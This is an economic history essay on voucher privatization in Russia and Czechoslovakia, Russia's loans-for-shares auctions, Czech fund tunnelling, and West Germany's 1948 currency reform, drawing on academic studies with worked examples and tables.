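From October 1992, savings banks handed out vouchers with a face value of 10,000 roubles (about $20) for a fee of 25 roubles (about five cents). Nobody had promised to redeem the vouchers at face value. Almost everyone had collected one by the end of January 1993.

A citizen could use the voucher to bid for shares in a particular firm, exchange it for shares in an investment fund, or sell it. Selling was easy because dealers bought vouchers on the street and dozens of exchanges traded them. The largest exchange, in Moscow, handled up to 100,000 vouchers a day.

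In a voucher auction, a firm typically offered about a fifth of its shares in the city where it was headquartered. Most bidders handed in their vouchers without naming a price, and each voucher bought more shares when fewer people bid. This gave insiders a reason to keep auctions quiet. The management of a hotel in central Moscow disguised its name before the sale, apparently hoping to get shares cheaply. Bidders recognized the hotel anyway, and the price they paid made it the second most valuable firm sold by July 1993, though it had 154 employees.

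Someone who sold a voucher in April 1993 got about $4.50. The average voucher then bought one and a half shares with a nominal value of 1,000 roubles, which were selling for about $3 each. In January it had bought four. What a voucher bought also varied enormously between auctions. Bidders for Preobrazhenskaya, a fishing company with 45,000 employees, valued the whole company at $118,000, so one voucher bought about a 26,000th of it. Bidders for ZIL, which made trucks and limousines and had 103,000 employees, valued it at $15.9 million, so a voucher bought one part in 3.5 million. Few people could judge whether either was a good purchase, because that depended on what the company would be worth later and whether small shareholders would see any of it. The luckiest bidders chose the gas monopoly Gazprom. Its market value rose from $4.3 billion in October 1995 to $307 billion in 2008, according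 to Treisman's *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010), so a stake held throughout and never diluted grew about seventyfold. Even people who waited only a few months to sell their vouchers did better, since a voucher sold for more than $20 after Yeltsin defeated parliament in the autumn of 1993.

At the prices of early 1993, Russian industry was worth very little per person. Boycko and colleagues estimated that the auctions had sold about 3 percent of its shares for vouchers worth at most $150 million, which puts the whole of industry at about $5 billion. If the state had divided that equally among 150 million people, each would have received $33. The vouchers covered only about a fifth of a typical firm, or roughly $7 a person. The estimate leaves out the most valuable oil and gas companies, which the state had not yet begun to sell, but it is still very low. Russian manufacturers were worth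 about $100 per employee, compared with about $100,000 for American ones.

Old machinery partly explains the low valuations. But Russian wages were about a tenth of Western ones, while company values were about a thousandth. A shortage of money doesn't explain the rest of the gap, since foreigners could bid and Russians had moved perhaps $15 billion abroad in 1992 alone. Boycko and colleagues concluded that buyers expected to lose about 99 percent of the firms' value to workers through wages and benefits, to managers through theft, and to the government through taxes and interference. On this explanation, selling a voucher for a few dollars was reasonable, and the people who bought vouchers were betting that shareholders' rights would improve.

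Investment funds might have given small investors some influence over companies. By the summer of 1993, about 550 funds, modelled on the Czech ones, had collected 25 million vouchers from 12 million people. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski's *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* surveyed 148 of the funds, which held shares in about 5,000 companies. It found that the funds had relatively little influence on how these companies were run, because insiders dominated the companies.

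### The case for paying off the insiders

Boycko and colleagues thought the programme would have been impossible without giving shares to insiders. Managers already controlled the firms in practice and had a strong lobby in parliament, where other deputies wanted workers to own everything. Shleifer and Vishny (1994) observed that workers in Poland did not accept that the government alone was entitled to sell their companies. By offering Russian workers a large stake, the reformers won over the supporters of worker ownership and could outvote the managers who opposed privatization. The less visible concession to managers was that nobody forced a large outside shareholder on them. The reformers had considered a Polish-style scheme in which big mutual funds would own the firms, but rejected it partly because managers would have fought it and partly because they expected politicians to end up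 controlling the funds.

Local governments, which got the money from selling shops, mostly let privatization go ahead, while the central ministries, which got nothing, fought it at every step. This is decent evidence that the concessions won consent, although it doesn't show whether smaller ones would have been enough. The adviser who later defended the bargain recalled in The Moscow Times wanting vouchers introduced quickly, as a counterweight to the managers, before they had stripped the firms of everything valuable.

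The reformers also thought that giving shares to insiders would make firms more efficient. They reasoned that politicians want firms to keep unneeded workers, because layoffs lose votes, and offer subsidies in return. Suppose the unneeded workers cost a firm 100 a year. A manager who owns no shares loses little by keeping them, so a modest subsidy may persuade him. If he owns a fifth of the firm, keeping them costs him 20, so the politician has to offer more. Vouchers and shares were also tradable, so the reformers expected better owners to buy out worse ones, much as in the Coasean argument about land.

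Some of this was already happening in 1993. At ZIL, seven large investors bought nearly all of the shares on offer. But surveys of 55 privatized firms found that insiders held between 60 and 70 percent of the shares on average, and outsiders less than 20. In the survey that counted managers separately, they owned 17 percent, well above what the rules reserved for them. They had bought more at auctions and from their own workers, sometimes with money borrowed from the company. Many also controlled their workers' votes, either formally through trusts or by persuasion. Boycko and colleagues, who reported all this, worried that such managers would be hard to remove.

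### Loans for shares

The most notorious sales came after the voucher programme had ended, and the buyers paid in money, although the failure of the vouchers is often blamed on the oligarchs, the tycoons who came to control much of Russia's oil and metals. The government had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatization in 1995 but had raised about $36 million by September. Parliament had banned the privatization of oil companies. Vladimir Potanin, a banker, suggested that businessmen lend the government money and hold state shares as security.

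According to Treisman, the lenders managed the shares in trust, and if the government had not repaid them by September 1996, they could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit. The original list had 43 companies, but most managers got their companies removed, and businessmen lent about $800 million against stakes in 12 companies. The government never repaid the loans, and the lenders sold the shares, usually to themselves.

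Banks ran the auctions, excluded rivals on technicalities, and often won through front companies with bids just above the minimum. More than once, a disqualified bidder opened his envelope to show he had bid tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars more than the winner. The oil company Surgutneftegaz held its auction in a remote Siberian town whose airport closed that day, and its own pension fund won.

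The businessmen would get to keep the shares only after the presidential election of June 1996, which many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to win. Zyuganov might cancel the deals, so they had a strong interest in Yeltsin's victory. The common account is that Yeltsin traded the companies for their support. Treisman doubts that he needed to, since they already had good reason to fear the Communists. Vladimir Gusinsky, for example, won nothing in the auctions but still used his television network to support Yeltsin. The election also doesn't explain why the government let the businessmen keep the shares afterwards, when it could have repaid the loans and resold some of the stakes for more. Treisman guesses that officials were too busy keeping a very sick president alive to start a fight with the bankers.

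His more controversial claim is that the oligarchs did not pay absurdly little. He compares what the state received with the stakes' market value when the auctions began:

| Company | Stake | Winner | State received ($ million) | Market value, October 1995 ($ million) | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos (oil) | 45% | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 160 | 291 | 45% |
| Sibneft (oil) | 51% | Boris Berezovsky | 107 | 128 | 16% |
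| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | Vladimir Potanin | 230 | 264 | 13% |
| LUKoil (oil) | 5% | Its own management | 41 | 383 | 89% |
| Surgutneftegaz (oil) | 40% | Its own pension fund | 88 | 288 | 69% |

Khodorkovsky, Berezovsky and Potanin together paid about 27 percent less than the market price, or 41 percent less if the stakes are valued at August and September 1996 prices. Treisman points out that governments elsewhere have sold shares at an average discount of about 34 percent. The buyers also risked losing their stakes. The investor George Soros reportedly told Berezovsky's side that the Sibneft stake was worthless because the Communists would win and take it back.

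This is persuasive against the idea that the market value was many times what the oligarchs paid, but the comparison makes their deals look fairer than they were, for two reasons. First, the 1995 market price was for small holdings in companies whose managers could cheat small shareholders. A stake of 45 or 51 percent offered a good chance of gaining control, and with it the ability to cheat the others, so it must have been worth more per share. Second, a government that sells shares cheaply in an ordinary public offering can spread the discount among thousands of investors, whereas here it went to three men.

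On these figures, the biggest bargains went to Soviet-era managers, the "red directors". Those at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz got a combined discount of $542 million, compared with $185 million for the three oligarchs. But this leaves out $227 million of Surgutneftegaz's tax arrears, which the winner had to pay off within ten days, so the gap is probably smaller. Treisman's better evidence is Gazprom, where the state exchanged shares worth $2.5 billion at 1995 prices for vouchers. At least $1 billion of these shares went to the company's managers and workers. By this measure, insiders at Gazprom alone got more from vouchers than the three oligarchs got from loans for shares.

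Treisman also notes that only eight of Russia's 87 billionaires in 2008 had taken part in loans for shares. Counting people understates the scheme's importance. In 2004 the groups that owned Yukos, Sibneft and Norilsk Nickel held about 43 percent of the combined wealth of the 22 largest business groups. Most of this wealth came from the later rise in share prices, but these groups could benefit from that rise because they had won the auctions.

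### Did better owners take over?

The reformers had predicted that trade would move firms to better owners. Kraakman, Black and Tarassova (2000) had supported rapid privatization, and they wrote *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* to explain why it had disappointed them. They blame self-dealing, in which the people who control a company do business with themselves at its expense. An oil company's manager might sell its oil cheaply to a trading firm he owns. If he holds 17 percent of the oil company and diverts $100, he gains $100 and loses only $17 on his shares. Kraakman and colleagues argue that mass privatization leads to self-dealing on a huge scale unless a country already has good institutions for controlling it, and that a country just leaving central planning is unlikely to have them. Fox and Heller, in *Lessons from Fiascos in Russian Corporate Governance*, also trace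 the trouble to how Russia first distributed the shares.

Ownership did change hands, but it became very concentrated. Guriev and Rachinsky (2005), in *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism*, traced the owners of about 1,700 large firms in the summer of 2003. The 22 largest private groups accounted for 42 percent of the jobs and 39 percent of the sales in these firms. Those shares would be lower for the whole economy, because the sample consists of the biggest firms in the biggest industries. Ten families or ownership groups held 60 percent of the stock market, compared with less than 35 percent in every western European country studied and 58 percent in Indonesia before its 1997 crisis. The wealth of Russia's 26 billionaires equaled 19 percent of Russia's annual output, while the wealth of the 26 richest Americans equaled 4 percent of US output.

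Most of the 22 groups did not get their start from loans for shares. The older owners had typically run the same firms in Soviet times or supervised them from a ministry. The younger ones had cash when privatization began because they had made money in the late 1980s, when traders could buy at state prices and sell at closer to market prices. Kakha Bendukidze comes closest to what the reformers had hoped for. He collected many vouchers, used them to take control of the engineering firm Uralmash, and built a company that competed abroad. But he could do this because a great many people had given up their vouchers for very little.

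Others consolidated their holdings by issuing new shares to themselves, which shrank everyone else's stake, or by taking what belonged to outside investors. According to Guriev and Rachinsky, Khodorkovsky and Potanin were still doing this in 1999. By 2003, an oligarch who was a firm's largest owner controlled 79 percent of it on average. He had much less reason to steal from it, because diverting $100 now cost him $79.

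The firms do seem to have improved once this process was over. Between 1999 and 2003, output rose by 62 percent at the oil companies that oligarchs had won in loans for shares, by 46 percent at LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz, which red directors ran, and by 15 percent at three state-owned oil companies. Most of the gap is between state and private companies, and the red directors did nearly as well as the oligarchs, though Treisman gives the oligarchs much of the credit for Russia's recovery. Guriev and Rachinsky compared about 1,000 firms across industry and found that in 2002, after allowing for changes in labour and capital, productivity grew about 8 percentage points faster in oligarchs' firms than in firms with other private Russian owners. They found no significant difference in earlier years, and the oligarchs may have bought firms that were about to do well anyway.

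The reformers were partly right about resale, because some firms did reach more capable owners, although it took most of a decade. But their theory also depended on those owners paying a fair price, which would have compensated workers and voucher holders for their shares. Many small shareholders instead sold for very little or lost their stakes through dilution, so the change of owners did not spread the wealth.

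### Why owners might not want the rule of law

The reformers had also expected that once people owned property, they would press the government for courts and laws to protect it, but this didn't happen in the 1990s. In a 1999 survey, 73 percent of Russian firms had no confidence that the legal system would uphold their contracts and property rights, compared with 25 percent in Poland.

*After the Big Bang* (Hoff and Stiglitz, 2004) models what may have gone wrong. In the model, each person who controls a firm chooses whether to build it up or strip its assets, and this choice shapes their politics. Those who build want the rule of law because their investment will take years to pay off, while those who strip assets oppose it because they would not benefit from it and might be hurt by it. As more people strip assets, the rule of law becomes less likely, which makes building less attractive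 for everyone else.

In their numerical example, x is the share of people who strip, and the chance of getting the rule of law is (1 − x)². Building pays 1 under the rule of law and 1/4 without it. Stripping pays θ in either case, where θ is a person's talent for it, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person therefore strips if

θ > 1/4 + 3/4 · (1 − x)²,

and the share of people for whom this holds is 3/4 · [1 − (1 − x)²]. In equilibrium this must equal x itself, so x is either 0 or 2/3.

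If nobody strips assets, everyone earns 1, and nobody could do better. But this outcome is unstable. Suppose people expect 10 percent to strip. Then 14 percent find stripping worthwhile. Once people expect 14 percent, 20 percent do, and so on until two thirds are stripping and the chance of the rule of law has fallen to one in nine. Nearly everyone is then worse off than if all had built, even though each is responding sensibly to the others.

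Hoff and Stiglitz chose these numbers to produce a bad result, and with other numbers the good outcome can be stable. The model is most useful for showing what leads owners to strip assets rather than build. Oil is easier to strip than a factory, and very high interest rates make building less profitable. Free movement of capital also encourages stripping, since owners can move the money out of Russia to places where foreign courts will protect it. In a typical year between 1995 and 2001, more than $15 billion left the country. Hoff and Stiglitz also show that, among 14 former communist countries, those exporting more fuel and minerals had less secure property. They concede that the sample is too small to prove much and that weak law could itself have held back manufacturing. Hoff and Stiglitz (2005) extend the model by assuming that the rule of law could not fully protect owners who had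 stolen their assets, which gives those owners another reason to prefer a weak and corrupt state.

In Hoff and Stiglitz's 2004 model, no owner is powerful enough to arrange private protection. Konstantin Sonin's *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights* (2003) considers a society where the rich can. Where courts are unreliable, owners spend money on guards, lawyers and friendly officials. If adequate protection costs $1 million a year, an oil company can easily pay, but a small workshop can't afford it. Weak courts therefore hurt the oil company less than its smaller rivals, and its owner can use the same lawyers and officials to take other people's property. This is why the rich in Sonin's model oppose better public protection even after they stop acquiring property, whereas an owner in Hoff and Stiglitz's model should support the law once he starts building up what he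 owns.

The oligarchs' later behaviour partly fits both models. In 2000 they took over the main business lobby and campaigned for lower taxes, competent judges and a less intrusive bureaucracy. Guriev and Rachinsky found that they pushed much less for banking reform or a strong competition authority, which would mostly have helped new rivals. The carmakers among them won tariffs on used foreign cars that let them charge $2,000 to $4,000 more for a car costing $4,000 to $8,000.

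### How secure the captured wealth was

Weak courts had suited the oligarchs while the state was also weak. In July 2000 the new president, Vladimir Putin, met the leading oligarchs and informally offered not to reopen the privatizations if they paid their taxes and did not use their power against him. Khodorkovsky then criticized corruption in the administration and funded opposition parties. The authorities arrested him in 2003, and his partners were soon in prison or exile. Shares in Yukos, once the most valuable company in Russia, fell to about a fifth of their earlier price while oil was at a record high. The tax authorities then dismantled the company. Berezovsky and Gusinsky had already gone into exile.

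Guriev and Rachinsky think Putin could credibly threaten the oligarchs because most Russians wanted them expropriated. In a July 2003 poll, 77 percent said the state should revise the results of privatization, at least in part. But public resentment can't be the whole explanation. In a later survey of 28 post-communist countries, which Treisman cites, only 18.5 percent of Russians agreed that privatized companies should stay with their current owners without any change. The figure was even lower in Hungary, at 13 percent, although privatization had caused much less scandal there. Yet Hungarian firms had far more confidence in their courts in 1999 than Russian firms did. An unpopular owner in Hungary could expect some legal protection, whereas the oligarchs depended on the president's goodwill.

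In return, oligarchs also gave $10 million each in "voluntary" donations when the Kremlin renovated a palace near St Petersburg in 2003. The work cost $300 million, although a private firm had offered to do it for $56 million. Guriev and Rachinsky suggested that an oligarch's best option was to sell a large stake to a reputable foreign company, whose property the state would find harder to seize. Most of those who stayed out of politics kept their fortunes, and the number of Russian billionaires on the *Forbes* list rose from 26 in 2004 to 87 in 2008.

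## How did the Czechoslovak voucher auctions work, and who gained control?

Czechoslovakia held its auctions before Russia and reserved far fewer shares for insiders. Russian workers and managers could take 51 percent of their firm before the public could bid. A Czechoslovak firm privatized entirely through vouchers auctioned 97 percent of its shares, and the state kept the other 3 percent for possible claims by former owners. Insiders still gained control, but many of them were newcomers who ran the investment funds to which citizens had handed their vouchers.

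The government could afford to give firms away. The Czech budget deficit was 0.6 percent of annual output, compared with 3.8 percent in Poland, according to Tomáš Ježek in *The Czechoslovak Experience with Privatization*. The government also had few buyers. Household savings were negligible next to what the state owned, according to *The experience with privatization*, and foreigners invested only $1.6 billion in the country between 1989 and 1992. *Using vouchers to privatize an economy* (Svejnar and Singer, 1994) reports that the shares in the first voucher wave alone had a book value of about $11 billion.

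### Five rounds of bidding

Any adult citizen could buy a booklet of 1,000 points for 1,000 crowns, about $35 or a week's wages, and most of them, 8.57 million people, did. Bidding for 1,491 firms opened on 18 May 1992, with shares in every firm priced at three for 100 points. Citizens and funds sent in written bids, and officials compared the number of shares wanted in each firm with the number on offer.

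- If bidders wanted fewer shares than the firm was offering, they got what they had asked for. The remaining shares went into the next round at a lower price.
- If demand exceeded supply by less than 25 percent, individuals got everything they had asked for and the funds divided the rest in proportion to their bids. This applied only if each fund could have at least 80 percent of its bid.
- Otherwise nobody got any shares. Bidders got their points back, and the price rose for the next round.

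To find the new price, officials started by multiplying the old price by the ratio of demand to supply. This rule of thumb gives the right price if bidders spend the same number of points on a firm whatever its shares cost.

Suppose a glassworks offers 30,000 shares. In the first round they cost 33⅓ points each, and bidders ask for 60,000. Because demand is twice supply, nobody gets any shares and the price doubles to 66⅔ points. In the second round, individuals ask for 12,000 shares and funds for 21,000, which is 10 percent more than are on offer. The individuals get their 12,000 and the funds divide the other 18,000, so each fund receives 86 percent of its bid. If individuals had asked for 20,000 and funds for 13,000, the total would have been the same, but the funds would have received only 77 percent of their bids, so the sale would have failed and the price would have gone up again.

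In practice officials improvised a lot. They limited second-round prices to between 10 and 400 points, then cut the price of the least popular firms to about one point for the third round. So many bidders rushed to these bargains that demand for many large firms exceeded supply, and bidders got only 11 percent of all the shares in that round. Before the fifth round the government announced that it would be the last and urged people to keep bidding for the same firms. The officials' assumption about how people spend their points was finally correct, but only because people did as they were told. By December 1992 bidders had taken 93 percent of the shares.

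Hillion and Young, in *The Czechoslovak Privatization Auction*, conclude that the organizers mainly wanted to transfer the shares quickly and cared less about finding the right prices. The prices were still fairly informative. Filer and Hanousek (1997) compared them with later stock market prices and found that, after two or three revisions, published facts about a firm added nothing to what its voucher price already predicted, except for the smallest share issues. But Hanousek and Filer's *Lange and Hayek Revisited* shows that the prices never balanced supply and demand. Even in the last round of the first wave, between 12 and 16 percent of bids went unfilled. They see this as evidence against the economist Oskar Lange, who argued in the 1930s that socialist planners could find market prices by trial and error. For small investors, the fact that prices were informative matters more than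 the unfilled bids, because it suggests that most of the damage came after the auctions.

### Why people gave their points to funds

Before the bidding opened, citizens could give some or all of their points to one of 434 private investment funds in return for shares in the fund. They gave the funds 72 percent of all points. The 13 largest funds received 56 percent of those points, so their managers controlled about 40 percent of all points.

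Using a fund made sense because hardly anyone knew how to value a pulp mill, and a fund could spread the risk over dozens of firms. But few people showed much interest in the funds or the vouchers until the advertising began. *Finanční kriminalita v ČR*, a study of financial crime from the Czech state's criminology institute, describes the scheme as close to failure because so few people had bought voucher booklets. An advertising campaign by Viktor Kožený revived it. Kožený was a Czech emigrant who had returned in 1990, aged 27 and nearly penniless. He had an economics degree from Harvard and named his company Harvard Capital & Consulting.

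Kožený promised to pay back at least ten times the price of a booklet within a year and a day. Fortune (1996) reported that more than 800,000 people brought him their points. Ježek, then privatization minister, told the magazine that Kožený had promised something he did not possess. Other funds copied the offer, and some bought booklets outright for cash.

Kožený was offering about 10,000 crowns for a booklet that cost 1,035, including the registration fee. The shares had a book value of 35,000 crowns per booklet, and the economist Oldřich Kýn, cited by Svejnar and Singer, cautiously estimated their likely market value at 14,000. Kožený could expect to keep his promise unless prices collapsed. Soon after the Prague exchange opened in 1993, a booklet handed to him was worth $675, about 18 times what it had cost. Euromoney's *The bandit of Baku* accepts that he kept the promise. He also charged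 his investors $45 million in fees during the first year of trading, on assets of $1 billion.

Banks ran many of the other large funds, and the state still owned big stakes in the banks. A bank could lend to a firm and, through its fund, vote as one of the firm's main shareholders. Such a bank had little reason to push the firm to raise money elsewhere or to let it go bankrupt. Some banks came to own part of themselves because their funds had bid for the banks' shares. The criminology study notes that Czechs came to call this "bank socialism", and that many considered admitting the funds the programme's worst mistake. It also reports that Václav Klaus, the finance minister who led the programme, had opposed admitting them. But *Investment Privatization* (2002), an article in a Columbia Business School journal, credits the government with encouraging the funds, since somebody had to act as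 an owner.

The state kept other means of control too. *State Ownership and Control in the Czech Republic* (2009) traces the state's holdings from 1995 to 2005 and finds something like a corporate pyramid, in which the state could control firms through other firms. The state also held "golden shares", which let it veto major decisions. The firms it controlled mostly did worse than private ones.

Some people also had inside information about the auctions. In October 1994, during the second wave, police arrested the head of the voucher centre after he accepted more than eight million crowns in connection with the sale of a controlling stake in a dairy. He said the money was a deposit, but a court sent him to prison. State auditors then found that staff with access to the computer system could have told funds who owned which shares after each round, or how the bidding was going during a round.

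### Tunnelling

A fund manager who controls a firm can make money by running it well, but the fund's investors get most of the gain. The alternative is to move the firm's value to the people who control it, which Czechs called tunnelling. *Coase versus the Coasians* (Glaeser, Johnson and Shleifer, 2001) describes a typical scheme. The managers of a fund and of a firm it partly owns set up a new company together, often abroad. The fund sells its shares in the firm to this company for less than they are worth. The firm may then sell the new company goods or machinery cheaply too. The self-dealing is the same as in Russia, except that the fund's investors lose money as well as the firm's other shareholders.

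The best-documented early case involves one of Kožený's two dozen funds, which had assets of about $100 million. In July 1996 the Czech finance ministry ruled that the fund had broken the law in several ways, according to a copy of the confidential ruling obtained by Fortune. The fund had agreed in advance to sell six leading stocks at a loss of $6.3 million, when the market price would have given it a gain of nearly $10 million. It had lost another $1.5 million selling shares in three companies that Kožený and a partner, the financier Michael Dingman, later controlled. It had paid $11 million to a brokerage that Kožený owned, as a "down payment" on shares that never arrived. It had also charged investors nearly $8 million for advertising that the management fee should have covered.

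The ministry imposed the largest fine the law allowed, $37,000, which was the price of a thousand voucher booklets. Kožený also agreed to repay $6.8 million. He denied selling below market prices and said the trades took place before official trading began, so he could not have known the market price.

By then the investors had little control over what happened to their money. Kožený had called a shareholders' meeting in a village four hours' drive from Prague and turned the funds into an industrial holding company. Shares in one fund fell 22 percent in a week. He told Fortune that he bought 51 percent of the funds' shares as the price fell. In July 1996 he and Dingman merged everything into a company in Cyprus that published no accounts. The main fund's shares lost 83 percent of their value in about a year, while the Czech market rose.

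Much of what the tunnellers did was legal, or at least not clearly forbidden. Large blocks of shares could be traded off the stock exchange at any price, and buyers did not have to reveal themselves. Someone who gained control of a company did not have to offer to buy the remaining shareholders' shares. Fund managers had no clear legal duty to their investors. Such weak rules also exist outside former communist countries. *Privatization and Corporate Governance* (Johnson and Shleifer 2004) cites work by Johnson, La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer showing that value can legally be taken out of companies through loopholes in many civil-law countries.

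Glaeser and colleagues blame the government's philosophy for the weak rules on the funds. Klaus, who became Czech prime minister in 1992, later said that all one had to do was apply the economics of the University of Chicago. Glaeser and colleagues don't think the funds lobbied for weak rules, the way Russia's managers lobbied for shares, because the government had settled on the rules before the funds existed.

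Poland's courts were about as slow as the Czech ones, but Poland had set up an independent securities commission in 1991. Companies there reported their finances every month. Shareholders had to identify themselves when their stake passed 10 percent, and had to bid for the remaining shares when it passed 50 percent. When a large bank's brokerage favoured insiders in a share sale, the commission took away the brokerage's licence over the finance ministry's objections. Between 1991 and 1998, 136 private companies sold shares to the public for the first time in Warsaw, and none did in Prague. Comparing two countries cannot establish what caused this difference, and the Prague exchange also suffered from starting with more than a thousand firms that had never asked to be listed. Still, the lack of any such sales in Prague suggests that Czech companies did not expect outside investors to pay a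 fair price for their shares.

### Did concentrated ownership help the firms?

*Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* finds that ownership was already quite concentrated in 1996 and became more so by 1999. Industrial companies added the most to their holdings, so the funds were often only the first owners. Many economists had feared that vouchers would leave firms with thousands of tiny shareholders and nobody in charge, but this problem did not last.

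The effect of ownership on firms' performance is less clear. In *Ownership Concentration and Corporate Performance in the Czech Republic*, Claessens and Djankov (1999) found that among 706 firms from 1992 to 1997, those with more concentrated ownership were more profitable and produced more per worker. But the result became fragile once they allowed for the type of owner and for the possibility that investors had taken large stakes in firms that were already doing well. The study of 1996 to 1999 found that concentration alone did not explain changes in performance. *Performance of Czech voucher-privatized firms* (Kočenda, 2003) also found no clear effect from changes in ownership, and only a limited effect from foreign owners.

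These averages may hide opposite effects, because concentrated ownership will seem to make little difference if some dominant owners rebuild their firms and others empty them. Cull, Matesova and Shirley (2001), in *Ownership Structure and the Temptation to Loot*, therefore ask how the design of the privatization affected what happened to firms. Reported profits are also a poor guide where owners are tunnelling, because the missing money shows up in someone else's accounts.

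### Did shares win votes?

Giving shares away may make political sense even if it does little for the firms. *Machiavellian Privatization* (Biais and Perotti, 2002) models a country with two parties, in which the median voter (the one in the middle, whose vote decides the election) would normally favour redistribution. Suppose the left-wing party would give this voter benefits worth 1,000 crowns, but its policies would reduce the value of shares by a fifth. If the voter owns shares worth more than 5,000 crowns, the loss on them would exceed the benefits, and the voter would do better to vote for the right. A right-wing government can therefore try to stay in power by getting enough shares to voters in the middle.

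The government may have to sell the shares cheaply, because such people are not rich and would not otherwise buy enough. An earlier version of the paper, *Machiavellian Underpricing*, adds that the discount must be larger in a more unequal country, where the median voter is poorer. In the extreme case, the state gives the shares away, as with vouchers.

Klaus's elections give the model only weak support. His party and a small ally won about 30 percent of the Czech vote on 5 and 6 June 1992, while the first round of bidding was still open. Nobody owned voucher shares yet, although millions of people held booklets that would be worthless if a new government cancelled the scheme. By the 1996 election both waves were over. Klaus's party again won about 30 percent, but the Social Democrats rose from under 7 percent to 26, and his coalition lost its majority. He might have done worse without the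 vouchers. But about three quarters of eligible Czechs had taken part, so the median voter had very probably owned some shares, and the vote still shifted far to the left. The shares may have been worth too little to change many votes. On Kýn's estimate a booklet was worth a few months' wages, which is small compared with a pension.

*A Spoonful of Sugar* (Earle and Gehlbach, 2003) tests the idea more directly, using a January 1996 survey of 1,459 Czechs' opinions on reform, markets and democracy. People who had kept their shares were more favourable to reform, but having taken part in the scheme made little difference by itself. The model predicts this, since someone who has sold has nothing left to protect. But people who already liked markets may also have been more inclined to keep their shares, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. Taiwan had restricted resale by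 its new landowners for up to ten years, whereas Czechs could sell as soon as they found a buyer.

### The case for speed, and Poland's alternative

Defenders of the scheme point out that it achieved its designers' aims. In seven months, officials with no experience of privatization moved most of the shares in nearly 1,500 firms out of state hands, and most adults took part. A slower government might have lost its chance to privatize. In *Voucher privatization*, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1994) extend to the Czech scheme their earlier argument about Russia, that a politically feasible programme can also be reasonably efficient.

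This is a good argument for vouchers, but it doesn't explain why the government left out rules on disclosure and takeovers. Poland had passed such rules before the Czechoslovak auctions began. The Czech government introduced several of them from 1996 and created an independent securities commission in 1998. By then, most of the companies listed in Prague had left the exchange.

Poland's mass privatization was much slower. In 1995 the state set up 15 national investment funds, hired professional managers to run them, and assigned them just over 500 firms. Each firm had a lead fund that held a third of its shares and was responsible for it from the first day. Citizens bought a cheap certificate that they could exchange for a share in every fund. They did not have to value firms or choose between funds, so nobody could win their certificates by promising a tenfold return. But the government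 chose who supervised the funds, the kind of political control that Russia's reformers had feared when they rejected a similar plan. Poles also had to wait for their certificates until almost three years after the first Czechoslovak wave had ended.

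## Who gained and who lost in West Germany's currency reform of 1948?

Unlike the resets in Russia and Czechoslovakia, which gave away state-owned firms, West Germany's reset of 1948 left factories and farmland with their owners. The occupying powers replaced the currency, and people who kept their wealth in money lost more than nine tenths of it, while those who owned land, buildings, shares or stocks of goods kept what they had. Four years later the new republic tried to correct this result with a levy on the wealth that had survived.

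From 1936 the Nazi government paid for rearmament and war by creating money on a large scale, while fixing prices and rationing food. Because prices could not legally rise, the extra money piled up in wallets and savings accounts. After 1945 the controls stayed in force and there was even less to buy. Anyone with something useful to sell preferred to barter it or keep it.

If a country has ten times as much money as it needs to buy everything on sale at official prices, its government can free prices and let them rise tenfold, or cancel nine marks in every ten and leave prices roughly where they are. Either way, a savings account loses 90 percent of what it could buy at official prices. Much of the German savers' loss therefore came before the Deutschmark, because the Reich had borrowed their deposits and spent them on the war. The remaining question was whether other people should share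 the loss.

Germans had strong feelings about this because the hyperinflation of 1923 had put most of the cost of the First World War on savers and other creditors. Hughes (1991), in *Lastenausgleich unter Sozialismusverdacht*, describes how politicians then dismissed these creditors' demands for compensation and drove many of them towards anti-democratic parties, often the Nazis.

### What changed in June 1948

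Charles Saltzman's *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Occupied Areas*, written in early June 1948, summarizes the plan. Officials would secretly brief the banks and rationing offices and move the new notes into place. On Sunday 20 June, people in the three western zones would hand in their old Reichsmarks and each receive the same amount of new money. A week later the military governments would convert everything else.

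The equal sum came to 60 Deutschmarks, 40 at once and 20 later, in exchange for 60 Reichsmarks. Employers received a similar allowance for each employee. The plan Saltzman summarized would have converted 10 percent of larger holdings, blocked another 10 percent and cancelled the remaining 80. The final terms were harsher. Savers got 10 Deutschmarks for every 100 Reichsmarks, and the authorities blocked half of that. In October they cancelled 70 percent of the blocked half, so a saver who started with 100 Reichsmarks ended up with 5 + 1.5 = 6.5 Deutschmarks.

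Most private debts also shrank to a tenth. But Hauser (2011) explains in *Zwei deutsche Lastenausgleiche* that wages, rents and other regular payments continued at one Deutschmark for each Reichsmark. Someone with a job and no savings therefore lost almost nothing and could at last spend his pay. Merchants and manufacturers who had hoarded goods did particularly well, because they could now sell them for money worth having. They hardly needed to know the secret date of the reform, since people had long expected it.

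Three invented households show how differently the reform treated people. The saver has 10,000 Reichsmarks in a savings bank. The manufacturer has no debts and owns a factory and stocks assessed at 100,000 Reichsmarks. The refugee fled Silesia, where she lost a house and workshop assessed at 50,000 Reichsmarks. Each receives the 60 marks. The last column applies the later laws but ignores allowances and exemptions.

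| | Before June 1948 | By the end of 1948 | Under the laws of 1952 and 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | 10,000 Reichsmarks | 650 Deutschmarks | Topped up to 2,000 Deutschmarks, if the savings dated from before 1940 |
| Manufacturer | Factory and stocks worth 100,000 | The same factory and stocks | Owes 50,000 Deutschmarks, payable until 1979 |
| Refugee | Claims to lost property, which nobody will pay | The same claims | About 20,000 Deutschmarks plus interest, on the scale in force in 1961 |

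The manufacturer had been ten times as rich as the saver on paper, and by the end of 1948 he was more than 150 times as rich. This exaggerates the change, because the saver could never have bought a tenth of a factory with his 10,000 Reichsmarks. But before the reform, the saver could still hope that the state would make someone else bear part of the loss.

### How the capital levy fell out of the plan

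Holtfrerich, in *Edward A. Tenenbaum and the Deutschmark*, gives Tenenbaum, an American official, the key role in shaping the reform and carrying it out. Germans usually credit the reform to Ludwig Erhard, later economics minister and then chancellor, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The American Behind the Deutsche Mark* (2018). Erhard chaired a group of German experts who drafted a plan in 1947 and 1948.

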